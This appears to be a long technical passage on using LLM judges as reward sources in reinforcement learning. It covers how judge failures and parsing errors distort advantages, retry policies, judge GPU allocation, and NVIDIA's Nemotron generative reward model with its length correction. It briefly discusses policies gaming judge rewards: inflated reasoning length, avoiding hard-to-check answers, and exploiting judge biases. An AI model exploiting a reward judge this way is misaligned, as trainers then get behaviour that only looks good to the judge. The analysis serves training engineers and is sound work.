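Relax's sample function gives a reward only when the judge replies with exactly "1". Relax's troubleshooting documentation lists replies such as "1." and text on several lines among the causes of a judge that always seems to return 0. If a team switched to a judge that ends its replies with a full stop, every reward would be 0. Nothing would crash, and the judge's health endpoint would still return "healthy" because the service is up and answering. The function saves the judge's raw reply next to the score, so the team could find the fault by counting replies that are neither "1" nor "0".

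verl's sample function, in Ding's documentation, handles two kinds of failure in opposite ways. If the last paragraph of the judge's reply isn't an integer, the function catches the error and returns 0. If the request itself fails, the sample function doesn't catch the error, so it passes up to the reward worker and may stop the step. The network failure is at least visible. The parsing failure looks the same as a verdict of "wrong", and this function returns only the score, without the reply.

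Parsing failures may also affect some answers more than others. If the judge reaches its token limit while checking a long or unusual solution, its reply ends mid-argument and the solution gets 0. Training on those rewards could teach the policy to avoid solutions that are slow to check, even correct ones.

The function also accepts any integer, even if the prompt asks the judge for 1 or 0. In the earlier problem about the number of divisors of 60, if the judge works through the problem and ends with its own answer, 12, on the last line, the function returns a reward of 12. If this happens to one wrong answer in a group of eight with four correct answers, the group's mean reward becomes 2, the wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.46, and each correct answer gets −0.25. Checking that the number is in the allowed range would prevent this.

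### Timeouts and retries

verl's sister project VeRL-Omni has more careful rules for failed requests. VeRL-Omni's *Using an External HTTP Scorer Service* describes a client that sends each finished image to an outside scorer. The client waits up to 120 seconds for a reply and makes up to three attempts, with a pause of half a second after the first failure and twice as long after the second. It retries faults that may go away by themselves, such as a lost connection, a timeout, a server error or a message that the server is too busy. It gives up at once on a malformed reply or a request that the server rejects as invalid, as a second try would probably fail in the same way.

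If every attempt fails and the setting "required" is true, training stops. If the setting is false, which is the default, the software sets the score to 0 and continues. The default lets a long run continue, but the failure then looks like an ordinary score of 0 in the rewards.

How long three attempts last depends on how the scorer fails. If it accepts a connection and then hangs, the client gives up after just over six minutes (three 120-second timeouts plus 1.5 seconds of pauses). If the scorer's process has died, its machine will normally refuse the connection immediately, and all three attempts can be over in about 1.5 seconds. A replacement that takes 109 seconds would then arrive too late, and every image that finished in the meantime would have a score of 0. With the same doubling pauses, eight retries instead of two would keep the client trying for 127.5 seconds. It makes sense to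 measure how long the judge takes to restart before setting the number of retries.

Client retries matter because the server can't recover everything. According to Ray's documentation, Ray Serve, which runs Relax's judge, replaces failed copies of a service. But when a whole machine crashes, its network connections and internal queue of requests are lost, and only the client still has a record of which answers need a score.

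A healthy judge can cause timeouts too. VeRL-Omni sends all the samples in a batch at the same time. If a batch has 512 samples and the scorer handles 16 at once at 5 seconds each, scoring them all takes 160 seconds. By the 120-second limit it has scored 384, and the other 128 requests time out. If the scorer keeps working on requests that the client has abandoned, the retries add to the load. Ding describes a reward manager in verl that limits simultaneous requests. It is intended for outside services with usage limits, but it would also help with a small judge.

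### Partial and total outages in a group of eight

We can derive how much harm a filled-in zero does from the advantage formula, for any system that uses the formula with rewards of 1 and 0. If the judge gets every verdict right in the earlier group of eight answers, four correct and four wrong, the correct answers have an advantage of +0.94 and the wrong ones −0.94.

If the requests for two of the correct answers fail and the software scores those answers 0, the rewards are the same as for a group with only two accepted answers. The two correct answers whose requests failed get an advantage of −0.54, so the update makes them less likely, just as it does the wrong answers. The advantage of the other two correct answers rises to +1.62.

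If the software drops the two failed answers instead, six remain, two of them correct. The mean is 0.333 and the standard deviation is 0.516, so the correct answers get +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.65. These values differ from the full group's because the prompt now looks harder than it was, but training still pushes every remaining answer in the right direction.

| What happens | Correct answers with a verdict | Correct answers whose requests failed | Wrong answers |
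|---|---|---|---|
| No request fails | +0.94 | none | −0.94 |
| Two fail and score 0 | +1.62 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Two fail and the software drops them | +1.29 | no effect on the update | −0.65 |
| All eight fail and score 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

When all eight requests fail, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the training method also penalises drift from a reference copy, only that penalty still affects the policy, and a long outage would slowly pull it back toward the copy. Otherwise, the outage mainly wastes computing time. A partial outage is worse for the policy than a total one, because correct answers whose requests fail score 0 and training makes the policy less likely to produce them.

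A partial failure is harder to notice than a total outage, which drops the average reward to zero. If 5 percent of requests fail at random and half the answers are correct, the average falls only from 0.50 to 0.475, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. But in a group with four correct answers, the chance that at least one loses its reward is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent.

Choosing a different number doesn't solve the problem, because no fixed number is neutral in every group. NVIDIA's refusal example gives 0.5 for an unclear verdict, which is neutral when half of the other answers in the group earn 1 and half earn 0. But in a group with one correct answer, six wrong ones and one unclear verdict, the unclear answer gets an advantage of +0.84. Under a rubric with negative weights, even a score of 0 can reward a bad answer that would otherwise have scored less.

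### Keeping failures apart from verdicts

The scoring function should return a status as well as a number, so that a rejected answer and a missing verdict are recorded differently. The software can then resend the failed requests. This takes little compute, because the judge needs only the same text as before and the policy doesn't have to generate anything. Retrying after a missing verdict is also safer than retrying after a rejection, which would give wrong answers extra chances to pass.

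If the retries also fail, the software can leave the answer out of the mean and standard deviation. If the code requires a fixed group size, the software can keep the answer in the batch and set its advantage to zero after calculating them. A group with only one verdict left has no standard deviation, so the software has to skip it.

Dropping answers that the judge fails to score is fair only if the failures are unrelated to the answers. If the judge reads whole solutions, long ones take longer to process and are probably more likely to time out. Dropping those means the policy learns mostly from its short answers. Scoring them 0 would be worse, because it would directly push the policy away from long answers. Comparing the lengths of failed and successful requests would reveal the problem.

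*tinker_cookbook.rl.RetryOnFailure*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a strategy that avoids incomplete groups by replacing a failed rollout with a new one in a fresh environment. If the retries run out, it cancels the remaining work and raises the error, to avoid what the company calls "partial-group bias". When only the judge has failed, this strategy wastes computation, because the policy must generate another answer even though it had already finished one. It can also introduce a bias toward shorter rollouts, because when a rollout exceeds its time limit, the replacement that succeeds will tend to be shorter.

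## Performance measurements: what separate judge hardware costs and saves

The main economic argument for giving the judge its own GPUs is that an operator can add judge capacity without adding any for rollout or training. But the judge's work comes in bursts, and GPUs that are idle for most of each step may cost more than they save.

### When the rewards have to be ready

The most detailed record of these bursts comes from a service that scores CUDA code, which is written for NVIDIA GPUs. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 50 training steps of 2,048 answers each in *DistRS*. The service normally took around 50 seconds to compile an answer on CPUs and a few more to run it on a GPU. Requests peaked at more than 180 in ten seconds. None arrived while the policy was training, and few or none arrived at the start of each rollout, so the service received no new requests for roughly half of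 each step.

Requests arrive one at a time, as the policy finishes each answer, but the trainer takes the rewards as a batch. Let $r_i$ be the time at which the policy finishes answer $i$, and $s_i$ the time it takes to score that answer. If no request ever has to wait for a free scorer, the batch is complete at

$$T = \max_i\,(r_i + s_i)$$

Zhu and colleagues call the request that sets this maximum the critical request. Any delay to it delays training, but the other requests can wait as long as they finish by $T$.

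Take a batch of five answers and a judge that scores one answer at a time:

| Request | Answer finished (s) | Scoring time (s) | Earliest reward (s) | Can wait (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| B | 15 | 30 | 45 | 65 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 110 | 0 |
| E | 90 | 15 | 105 | 5 |

Here $T$ is 110 seconds. The critical request is D, even though the policy finishes E later, because D takes longer to score.

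Two copies of the judge are enough to finish scoring on time, although it would take three to keep any request from waiting, since A, B and C overlap. With two copies, C waits 20 seconds for the copy that is scoring A and gets its reward at 70 seconds, and D and E start as soon as they arrive. With one copy, the 145 seconds of scoring can't end before 155 seconds, so training starts 45 seconds late. Adding a second copy therefore saves 45 seconds per step, and adding a third saves no more time.

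The formula also shows that a well-supplied judge can delay training by at most the longest scoring time, since no $r_i + s_i$ can exceed the latest finishing time plus the longest scoring time. That delay is probably a fraction of a second for a judge that outputs a single digit, as in Relax's example, but it can be a minute or more for one that writes thousands of tokens.

However, nobody knows the scoring times in advance. Suppose C needs 90 seconds. With three copies, C still finishes at 110 seconds, but with two it starts at 40 and finishes at 130, which makes the batch 20 seconds late. The operator can't see that C is slow until it is too late to start it earlier.

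DistRS, the service that Zhu and colleagues built, chooses the number of workers in two steps. It first simulates the previous batch's arrival and scoring times with different numbers of workers to find the smallest number that keeps the delay within a set tolerance. This works because arrival patterns change slowly from one training step to the next. It then simulates each queued request running until its timeout, and tries a larger number of workers if that would make the batch late. In the example, a timeout of 90 seconds would rule out queuing C and bring back the third copy. In a test with one training job, the timeout check cut the average delay from 14.3 seconds to 2.1 but used slightly more GPUs.

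An LLM judge's token limit restricts how long a verdict can take, as the timeout does. At 50 tokens per second, a verdict capped at 4,096 tokens takes at most 82 seconds to generate.

### What DistRS saved

Zhu and colleagues replayed the recorded requests as six training jobs with staggered starts, sharing one service. Compared with giving each job enough workers that no request queued, DistRS reduced GPU time by a factor of 3.79 and CPU time by a factor of 1.98. When they closed the gaps between batches to imitate a system with separate GPUs for rollout and training, the factors were 3.49 for GPUs and 2.16 for CPUs. The average delay stayed below one second in both cases, while a full training step in the colocated case takes more than 600 seconds.

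These large savings come from a test that ran CUDA programs, not LLM judges. Each worker handled one request at a time, and each program needed a GPU to itself so that its running time could be measured fairly. A language model can process many requests together. It spends much of the time needed to generate a token reading its weights from memory, and a batch of requests can share one read. A short queue can therefore make an LLM judge more efficient, but not a GPU that runs one program at a time. The savings are also measured against a baseline with enough judge capacity to avoid queues altogether, which few teams would buy.

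The reasoning about deadlines does carry over, because it depends on how the trainer uses the rewards, not on what produces them. Systems that stream small batches to the trainer still have to wait for a complete group under GRPO, so the deadline applies to smaller units.

### How busy reserved judge GPUs are

Measurements on actual model judges come from three other systems. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) profiled a 7-billion-parameter judge on its own GPU. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, reserved four of 32 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter reward model during training on software-engineering tasks. *StageBreaker* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained video-generation models with a judge that examines the frames and reasons at length before giving a score.

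| System | Judge | GPUs reserved for the judge | Measured use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, RollPacker | 7B language model | One profiled | About 22.6% of processing units active |
| Gao and colleagues, RollArt | 7B language model | 4 of 32 | 7.4% average utilization |
| Peng and colleagues, StageBreaker | Vision-language model | 2 of 6 | Busy for 36% of the step |

The last column mixes different measures of utilization. A GPU generating text for a few requests can be busy all the time and still leave most of its processing units inactive, because it spends so long reading from memory. The StageBreaker figure measures the share of time the GPUs are busy, so it would probably be lower if it measured the share of units that are active. All three figures are nevertheless low, and RollArt's is extremely low. If utilization is a fair guide to the amount of work, four GPUs at 7.4 percent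 do about as much as 0.3 of a fully used GPU.

Low utilization shows that the judge hardware has idle time, which the operator can recover if there is other work for it that doesn't delay the critical request. It doesn't prove that the operator reserved too much hardware. In the five-request example, two copies of the judge work for 145 of the 220 seconds they have before the deadline, yet removing one delays training.

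### Why a fixed number of GPUs favors sharing

Idle judge GPUs matter most when the GPU budget is fixed, because every GPU given to the judge is one fewer for rollout and training. Peng and colleagues measured the effect on six GPUs with 72 GB of memory each. In the colocated version, all six GPUs generated the videos, then scored them, then trained the model. In the standalone version, two GPUs scored each video as soon as it was ready while the other four did everything else.

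The standalone judge slowed training by 20 to 29 percent. In the main comparison, across two training methods and two judges, training with it ran at 0.71 to 0.78 times the speed of the colocated version. At the low end, a step takes 41 percent longer.

In a trace of one configuration, the two judge GPUs were idle for 64 percent of the step. The other four generated the videos, then spent 13 percent of the step waiting for the last scores. Together, this idle time was (2 × 64 + 4 × 13)/6, or 30 percent of all GPU time. Because two GPUs were reserved for judging, each of the other four also had to generate six videos instead of four.

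Some arithmetic suggests that this result is not just bad luck with the settings. Let $q$ be the share of a colocated step that goes to judging, and let $f$ be the share of the GPUs that the operator reserves for a standalone judge. Assume that every kind of work speeds up in proportion to the GPUs it gets. The work other than judging then takes $(1-q)/(1-f)$ of the old step time, and the judging takes $q/f$. Even if the two overlap perfectly, the new step lasts at least

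$$\max\left(\frac{1-q}{1-f},\ \frac{q}{f}\right)$$

times as long as the old one. If $f$ is larger than $q$, the first fraction exceeds 1, and if $f$ is smaller, the second one does. The best possible result is a tie, at $f = q$. Separating the judge doesn't reduce the amount of work, so it can't beat a colocated system that keeps every GPU busy.

RollPacker, by Gao and colleagues, reports measurements for a 14-billion-parameter policy trained on 32 GPUs on a task with an LLM judge. Rollout took 71 percent of the step, training 22 percent and judging 7 percent. The paper also says that systems often reserve a fixed share of the GPUs for the judge, and gives 25 percent as an example. By the formula, reserving that much here would make each step 0.93/0.75, or 1.24, times as long. Reserving three of the 32 GPUs would make it only about 3 percent longer. A small machine can't be divided this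 finely, since the smallest share of six GPUs is a sixth.

Real systems with a separate judge can do better than a tie because colocation also wastes time. Moving models in and out of GPU memory takes time. More importantly, GPUs that have finished their short answers sit idle while others generate the longest ones. In RollPacker's measurements, the longest answers were 25 to 32 times as long as the median. If a separate judge scores the short answers during this wait, much of its work adds no time to training.

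StageBreaker's slowdown may not carry over to language models. Its video models run a fixed number of steps for every video, so all the videos take about the same time. That leaves little time for the judge to score finished videos while slower ones are still being generated. The slowdown from a standalone judge is probably larger in this test than it would be with a policy that writes text of very uneven length.

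### A judge as large as the training job

Rubric scoring can need a lot more hardware. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 16 H800 GPUs to train the policy and another 16 for the judge service. In each step, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, or 512 in all. The judge assessed each answer on every criterion separately, then gave it an overall rating from 0 to 10. With ten criteria per rubric, that would be 11 judgments per answer, or 5,632 per step.

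Some of their design choices reduce the time spent on judging. They write each rubric once, before training, so the service doesn't have to recreate the criteria for every answer. Small programs check fixed requirements, such as a word limit, instead of the judge. For criteria with a weight of 1 or 2, the judge answers without reasoning first, which made no noticeable difference to reward quality in early trials. The system scores answers during rollout where it can, so part of the remaining judging time adds no delay.

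Weng and colleagues report about 1,584 GPU-hours for training a 30-billion-parameter policy for roughly 800 steps. On 16 GPUs, that is 99 hours, or about seven and a half minutes per step. The total excludes the judge because several runs shared the service. A judge service used only by this run would have doubled the total to 3,168 GPU-hours. Omitting a shared judge can make judging appear to need no extra hardware, so it is worth checking for this omission when comparing judges with rule-based rewards.

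### Sharing GPUs with rollout

RollPacker recovers idle judge time by running the judge on the policy's GPUs during rollout. It uses NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets two programs use one GPU at the same time instead of taking turns. Neither the judge nor the policy fills the GPU's processing units by itself, so both can make progress.

GPU memory is the harder problem, because the policy uses most of it for the answers it is generating. RollPacker keeps many of the judge's layers in CPU memory and copies in the next layer while the GPU computes the current one. It keeps more layers on the CPU when answers are longer, because longer answers require more working memory. For answers of the maximum length, at least half of the judge's weights have to stay off the GPU.

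Overlapping copying with computation made scoring up to 1.4 times as fast as doing them in sequence, and using MPS made training steps up to 1.25 times as fast as sharing a GPU without it. Both results compare ways of sharing a GPU, so neither shows how a shared judge performs against one with its own GPU.

Gao and colleagues measured how much faster training runs when answers are scored during rollout instead of afterwards. It ran 1.48 times as fast with the 7-billion-parameter policy, 1.35 times with 14 billion and 1.18 times with 32 billion. But these runs mixed judged questions with mathematics and programming, and running the policy's programs takes a lot of the scoring time, so a task that uses only a judge might gain less. The gain also shrinks as answers get longer, because rollout takes up more of the step.

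Copying layers from CPU to GPU suits judges that give short verdicts better than judges that write out their reasoning. Half of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 7 GB at two bytes per parameter. A fast connection between CPU and GPU moves around 60 GB per second, so each pass through the model needs more than a tenth of a second of copying. A judge that gives its verdict in one token needs only one pass after reading the answer. For a judge that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the copying alone takes nearly two minutes, although a batch of answers can share each pass.

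Sharing also provides less fault isolation than a separate service. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that MPS does not guarantee that an error in one program won't affect the other. A crash in the judge could therefore stop the rollout engine too.

### Renting the judge by the request

Another approach is to run other jobs during the idle time. A judge's weights stay fixed during training, and it can score each answer without storing anything from previous ones. Any copy can therefore handle any request, and one pool of judges can serve many training runs.

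In RollArt, the user registers the judge's web address with the training system. When the policy finishes a task, the system sends the record of its actions to a serverless platform, which starts and stops copies of the judge according to demand. The training job doesn't have to set aside GPUs for the judge, so it can use them for rollout.

Gao and colleagues tested this by running three mathematics jobs at once on 16 GPUs. In the local version, eight GPUs trained the policy, four generated answers and four ran the judge. In the serverless version, the judge ran on the serverless platform, and the eight GPUs not used for training all generated answers. Utilization rose from 6 percent to 88 percent, and the average rollout time fell from 158 seconds to 77.

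Nearly all of the reduction in rollout time came from the serverless version having twice as many GPUs generating answers. The local version used 4 × 158, or 632, GPU-seconds for rollout, and the serverless version used 8 × 77, or 616. Sending the judging elsewhere didn't slow rollout down in this test. In RollArt's measurements, the network delay for a reward request averaged 0.01 seconds and was at most 2.1 seconds.

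The 16 GPUs do not include the platform's own, so the saving depends on what the platform charges for them. If the same judging keeps a GPU 88 percent busy instead of 6 percent, it should need about one-fifteenth as much GPU time. By this rough estimate, serverless judging stays cheaper until the platform charges around 15 times the price of a reserved GPU.

New copies of the judge also take time to start, probably nearly two minutes for a large model, based on the fault-injection tests. DistRS avoids most of this kind of wait by using the start of a rollout as a signal to prepare its workers, since no answers need scoring until later in the rollout.

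When several jobs share a judge, the order in which it serves requests affects both the delay and the number of GPUs needed. If one job's batch is almost complete when a second job sends hundreds of requests, a judge that works in order of arrival makes the first job's last few answers wait behind all of them. DistRS estimates $T$ for every batch and serves the batch with the earliest deadline first. In a test with two batches that started 100 seconds apart, first-come-first-served needed 1.5 times as many GPUs as DistRS to keep the delay to a few seconds.

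These savings depend on having somewhere to rent hardware from. Gao and colleagues state that a team without elastic computing capacity cannot use their serverless method. A company with several training runs can build its own shared pool, as Weng and colleagues did, but a single run on a fixed cluster has no other runs to share hardware with.

### Starting to train before the scores arrive

StageBreaker keeps the judge on separate GPUs and gives both groups of GPUs more work. Its most unusual step is to start training on an answer before the judge has scored it. It can do this because the reward enters the GRPO update only through the advantage, a single number that multiplies the rest of the update.

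For an answer $i$, let $\rho_k$ be the ratio of the new to the old probability of step $k$, and let $\nabla \log \pi_k$ be the direction in which to change the weights to make that step more likely. Leaving out constants, the answer contributes

$$A_i \sum_k \rho_k\, \nabla \log \pi_k$$

to the update. Computing the sum takes nearly all the work, and the sum doesn't depend on the reward. The training GPUs can calculate it while the judge is still reading. When the advantage $A_i$ arrives, one multiplication finishes the job.

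Clipping removes the terms with $\rho_k > 1+\varepsilon$ when the advantage is positive and the terms with $\rho_k < 1-\varepsilon$ when it is negative. StageBreaker therefore prepares two sums for each answer, one for each sign, and later discards the one for the wrong sign. The final update is the same as in ordinary training, apart from rounding.

Keeping two sums per answer takes little memory because Peng and colleagues use LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Training all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter policy would make each sum about 8 GB at two bytes per number, so two sums for each of 512 answers would take about 8 TB. The method is therefore much less practical for full training, at least when the judge falls far behind.

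Existing systems run the policy over each video twice during training, once to get the probabilities and once to calculate the update. StageBreaker also combines these into one run and moves work to the judge GPUs, which turn the policy's compressed output into video frames before scoring it and help with training afterwards. To divide the work, StageBreaker simulates every possible division using measured times and picks the fastest.

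The trace of one configuration shows how much each change contributes:

| Version | Speed relative to colocated |
|---|---|
| Judge on its own GPUs | 0.78 |
| Training starts before the scores arrive | about 1.0 |
| One run over each video instead of two | 1.13 |
| Judge GPUs take on other work | 1.41 |

In most of the other configurations, starting to train early reached only 0.79 to 0.96 times the colocated speed. The standalone judge became worthwhile only once its GPUs were no longer reserved for judging, when they were busy for 84 percent of the step, up from 36 percent.

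A colocated system could probably also combine the two runs over each video, since doing so has little to do with where the judge is located. If it gained the same factor of 1.13, StageBreaker's advantage would fall from 1.41 to about 1.25. That is still a good result for six GPUs, but it comes from one server, with times averaged over eight steps.

### Relax's speed measurements and its advice

Relax's main result is not evidence in favor of a standalone judge, though it is easy to mistake for it. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems and measured 225.9 seconds per step with colocation and 128.6 seconds in fully asynchronous mode, a speed-up of 1.76 times. With a 30-billion-parameter model that handles text, images and audio, the speed-up was 2.00 times.

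These figures cover asynchronous training as a whole. They don't show the effect of giving a generative judge its own GPU, because the description of the tests lists no such judge. In a third measurement, rollout and training ran on different GPUs but the trainer couldn't use outdated answers. A step took 201.0 seconds, only 1.12 times as fast as colocation. Most of the speed-up came from letting the trainer use answers from a policy one version old, so that rollout and training no longer had to wait for each other.

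The colocated baseline is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 51 seconds of the step to rollout and training and about 10 to switching between them, which leaves about 165 seconds unaccounted for. They list 16 GPUs for the comparison but say that colocation needs roughly half as many GPUs as separate clusters. If the asynchronous run used twice as many GPUs, its speed per GPU was 0.88 times that of colocation.

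The utilization figures from RollPacker, RollArt and StageBreaker support Relax's advice to colocate the judge, at least for a single job on a fixed number of GPUs. StageBreaker's slowdown measurement, the most direct test of whether to colocate, also supports it.

The advice applies less strongly to asynchronous training, which gives a judge on reserved hardware a steadier supply of work. The size of this advantage is unknown because none of these studies compares colocated and standalone judges in asynchronous training of a language model.

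### When a standalone judge pays

A team can begin by timing the judge in a colocated run. If judging takes 7 percent of the step, as in RollPacker's test, even a separate judge that needed no extra hardware and never delayed training would save only that 7 percent. It is hard to justify setting up and monitoring another service for that speedup alone. A separate judge could save much more time if judging takes 30 percent of the step.

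Adding GPUs for the judge, rather than reassigning existing ones, can shorten each step but increase the GPU-hours it uses. Suppose a team adds four GPUs to the 32 in RollPacker's test and overlaps all the judging with other work. Each step would take 7 percent less time on 12.5 percent more GPUs, so the GPU-hours per step would rise by about 5 percent (0.93 × 1.125 = 1.046). That may be worthwhile for a team with a deadline.

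Separate hardware can be cheaper when the judge runs well on GPUs that the policy doesn't need. Gao and colleagues compared six H20 GPUs with two H800s, which cost about the same in total. H20s compute more slowly but read memory faster. On a task in which the policy wrote long answers, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s. On a task with many short turns and a growing history to read, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53% as long as the H20s. These measurements are of rollout, but a judge also reads and writes text. A judge that writes long verdicts should suit the cheaper H20s, while one that reads long answers and replies with a digit should suit the H800s.

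Giving the judge its own GPUs is also the practical choice when it is too large to fit beside the policy, as with the 72-billion-parameter judge that Su and colleagues used for a 7-billion-parameter policy. This arrangement helps most clearly when several training runs share the judge, because bursts of requests from one run partly fill the idle time between bursts from the others. A team with one job, eight GPUs and a small judge gets none of these advantages and is better off colocating the judge with the policy. The judge can still run as a separate process on the shared GPUs, which makes it easy to restart or replace.

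## Training reports: how developers have used judge rewards at full scale

Developers often publish a technical report with a model they release. These reports are good evidence that judge rewards are usable outside small experiments, because the developers relied on them in expensive training runs. They also describe problems that appear only after many training steps. But the judge is one of dozens of parts of the training process, so a strong final model is weak evidence that the judge helped. To isolate the judge's effect, a team has to train the same policy with different judges, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) does with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reports from NVIDIA, vivo and Reflection AI include only partial comparisons of this kind.

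### How NVIDIA trained its judge

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the most complete account of a GenRM. The policy has 31.6 billion parameters and uses 3.2 billion of them per token. NVIDIA trained it on tasks with checkable answers, then used a GenRM to improve its chat replies, then went back to the checkable tasks.

The judge started out as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model with 235 billion parameters. It reads a conversation, the user's latest request and two candidate replies. After reasoning about the strengths and weaknesses of both replies, it gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first reply is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

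NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO as well, so the judge needed a reward of its own:

$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_1 - G_1| - |P_2 - G_2| - |P_r - G_r|$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the judge's helpfulness scores, $P_r$ is its ranking score, and each $G$ is the matching label in the training data. $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the verdict breaks the required format and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the labels are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge answers 5 and 2 with a ranking of 1. It is off by one on both the first reply's score and the ranking, so its reward is −2, compared with 0 for a perfect verdict.

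The judge loses 10 points for breaking the format, while the worst possible errors in the three numbers add up to only 13. That weight is sensible because a program has to read the verdicts, and a misread verdict easily becomes a false zero. NVIDIA also showed the judge each training pair in both orders so that it wouldn't learn to favor a position. The judge's accuracy rose steadily during training on two public tests of judges, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and on an internal set.

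### Sixteen comparisons instead of 120

At each step of policy training, NVIDIA had the policy write 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. Comparing every pair of answers takes 16 × 15/2, or 120, judge calls per prompt, which is 15,360 per step. In each call, a very large model reasons at length. At two bytes per parameter, the judge's weights alone take up about 470 GB, nearly all the memory of six 80 GB GPUs.

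NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle instead. The judge compares answer 1 with answer 2, answer 2 with answer 3, and so on, ending with answer 16 and answer 1. That takes 16 calls per prompt, or 2,048 per step. Each answer is compared twice, once in first position and once in second. If the judge adds a fixed bonus to whichever answer comes first, every answer gets the bonus once, so the advantages don't change.

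An answer's base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. The ranking score matters only when the judge gives both answers in a pair the same helpfulness score. In that case the software adjusts them:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5)$$

If both answers score 4 and the ranking is 3 (a slight preference for the first), they end up with 4.5 and 3.5. Oddly, the rule produces a stronger training signal when the judge's scores and ranking conflict slightly than when they agree. With scores of 4 and 4 and a ranking of 2, the answers end up three points apart (5.5 and 2.5), but with scores of 4 and 3 and the same ranking, they stay one point apart.

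The circle also makes an answer's reward depend on its neighbors. Suppose two answers are equally good and the judge gives every answer in the group a 4. If the first is between two answers that the judge slightly prefers and the second is between two slightly worse ones, the first gets 3.5 and the second gets 4.5. Comparing all pairs would nearly remove this difference, because the two answers would be compared with almost the same answers.

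Averaging fewer scores also leaves more random error in the reward. If the judge's errors are independent across comparisons, averaging 15 scores instead of two makes the error in an answer's reward about 2.7 times smaller but takes 7.5 times as many calls. More calls wouldn't reduce errors the judge makes every time, such as favoring bulleted lists.

### The length problem

When NVIDIA trained the policy on the base reward alone, the policy's responses could grow rapidly. Most of the growth was in the reasoning before the final answer, and the judge reads only the final answer, so NVIDIA distinguishes this growth from reward hacking. The policy was apparently reasoning longer to produce answers that the judge scored higher, much as models reason longer on hard mathematics problems, but most chat requests don't need that much reasoning.

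The correction compares the lengths of the answers within a group. For the reasoning part of answer $i$, with length $\ell_i$, the software calculates

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

so the shortest reasoning gets 1 and the longest gets 0. It subtracts the group's average $w$, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the base reward. It then does the same for the length of the final answer.

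Take a group of four with reasoning lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens:

| Reasoning length | $w$ | $w$ minus the average | Added to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | +0.44 | +0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | −0.56 | −0.28 |

Subtracting the average keeps the group's mean reward where it was, which makes the training logs easier to read but doesn't change the advantages.

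A relative length correction doesn't lower the rewards on a hard prompt just because it needs long answers. However, the adjustments for the shortest and longest answers always differ by half a point, even if the answers differ by only ten tokens. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar correction, for correct answers to checkable problems, that avoids this by treating any spread in length below 500 as 500. A difference of ten would then produce only a fiftieth of the full adjustment.

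NVIDIA adds a further 0.5 for the shortest reasoning in the group and 0.5 for the shortest final answer, but only if that answer's base reward reaches the group's 80th percentile. This condition is meant to keep the policy from learning to write short, bad answers. The main correction has no such condition. It gives a response that is shortest in both reasoning and final answer a full point over one that is longest in both, so the shorter response can win with a helpfulness score of 3.5 against 4.4.

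According to NVIDIA, verbosity fell by 30 percent during training without a loss of accuracy. Since responses had grown under the base reward, the correction very likely caused the fall, but NVIDIA gives no figures for the uncorrected run. The final results also don't isolate the GenRM's effect. Nemotron 3 Nano averages 67.65 on Arena-Hard v2, a test of chat quality, against 57.80 for a Qwen3 model of similar size, but the two models also differ in pretraining data and architecture, and another LLM judge, GPT-4.1, graded the test.

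### Back to all pairs in Nemotron-Cascade 2

Three months later, another NVIDIA team (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*) trained a policy from the same pretrained model, with the same kind of judge, the same length correction and again 16 answers per prompt. But this team gave up the main saving in computation and compared all 120 pairs of answers, to make sure that the training signals were "of high quality".

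They give no other reason, and they report no run with the circle for comparison. The arithmetic on neighbors and random error supports their decision, and the stage was short enough to make comparing all pairs practical. Over around 30 steps of 128 prompts, that took about 460,000 comparisons, while the circle would have taken about 61,000. A team planning hundreds of steps might well choose differently.

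Yang and colleagues do provide something that the earlier report lacks, which is a set of scores from before and after GenRM training. They compare it with on-policy distillation, in which the policy learns to match a teacher model's token probabilities on the policy's own answers. Both runs start from the same checkpoint:

| Training | Steps | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
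|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| GenRM | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| GenRM | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

The gain of about 30 points in creative writing is too large to be due to chance, and it is fairly strong evidence that a GenRM can teach a policy to write replies that other LLM judges prefer. The team had trained one of the distillation teachers with the GenRM, so the distillation result is weaker evidence against using a judge than it looks. The 52 steps do not include the training of that teacher. Distillation does let developers use the judge to train one model and then pass on what it learned to another without further judge calls.

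Judge rewards also had side effects on other skills. Training the policy both with and without a reasoning phase slightly improved its benchmark scores, but instruction-following dropped so much that Yang and colleagues kept only the version with reasoning. They placed the instruction-following stage before the GenRM stage, partly because instruction-following training tends to reduce chat quality, which the GenRM can later restore. This order let them leave the reward model out of the earlier stage, which saved compute.

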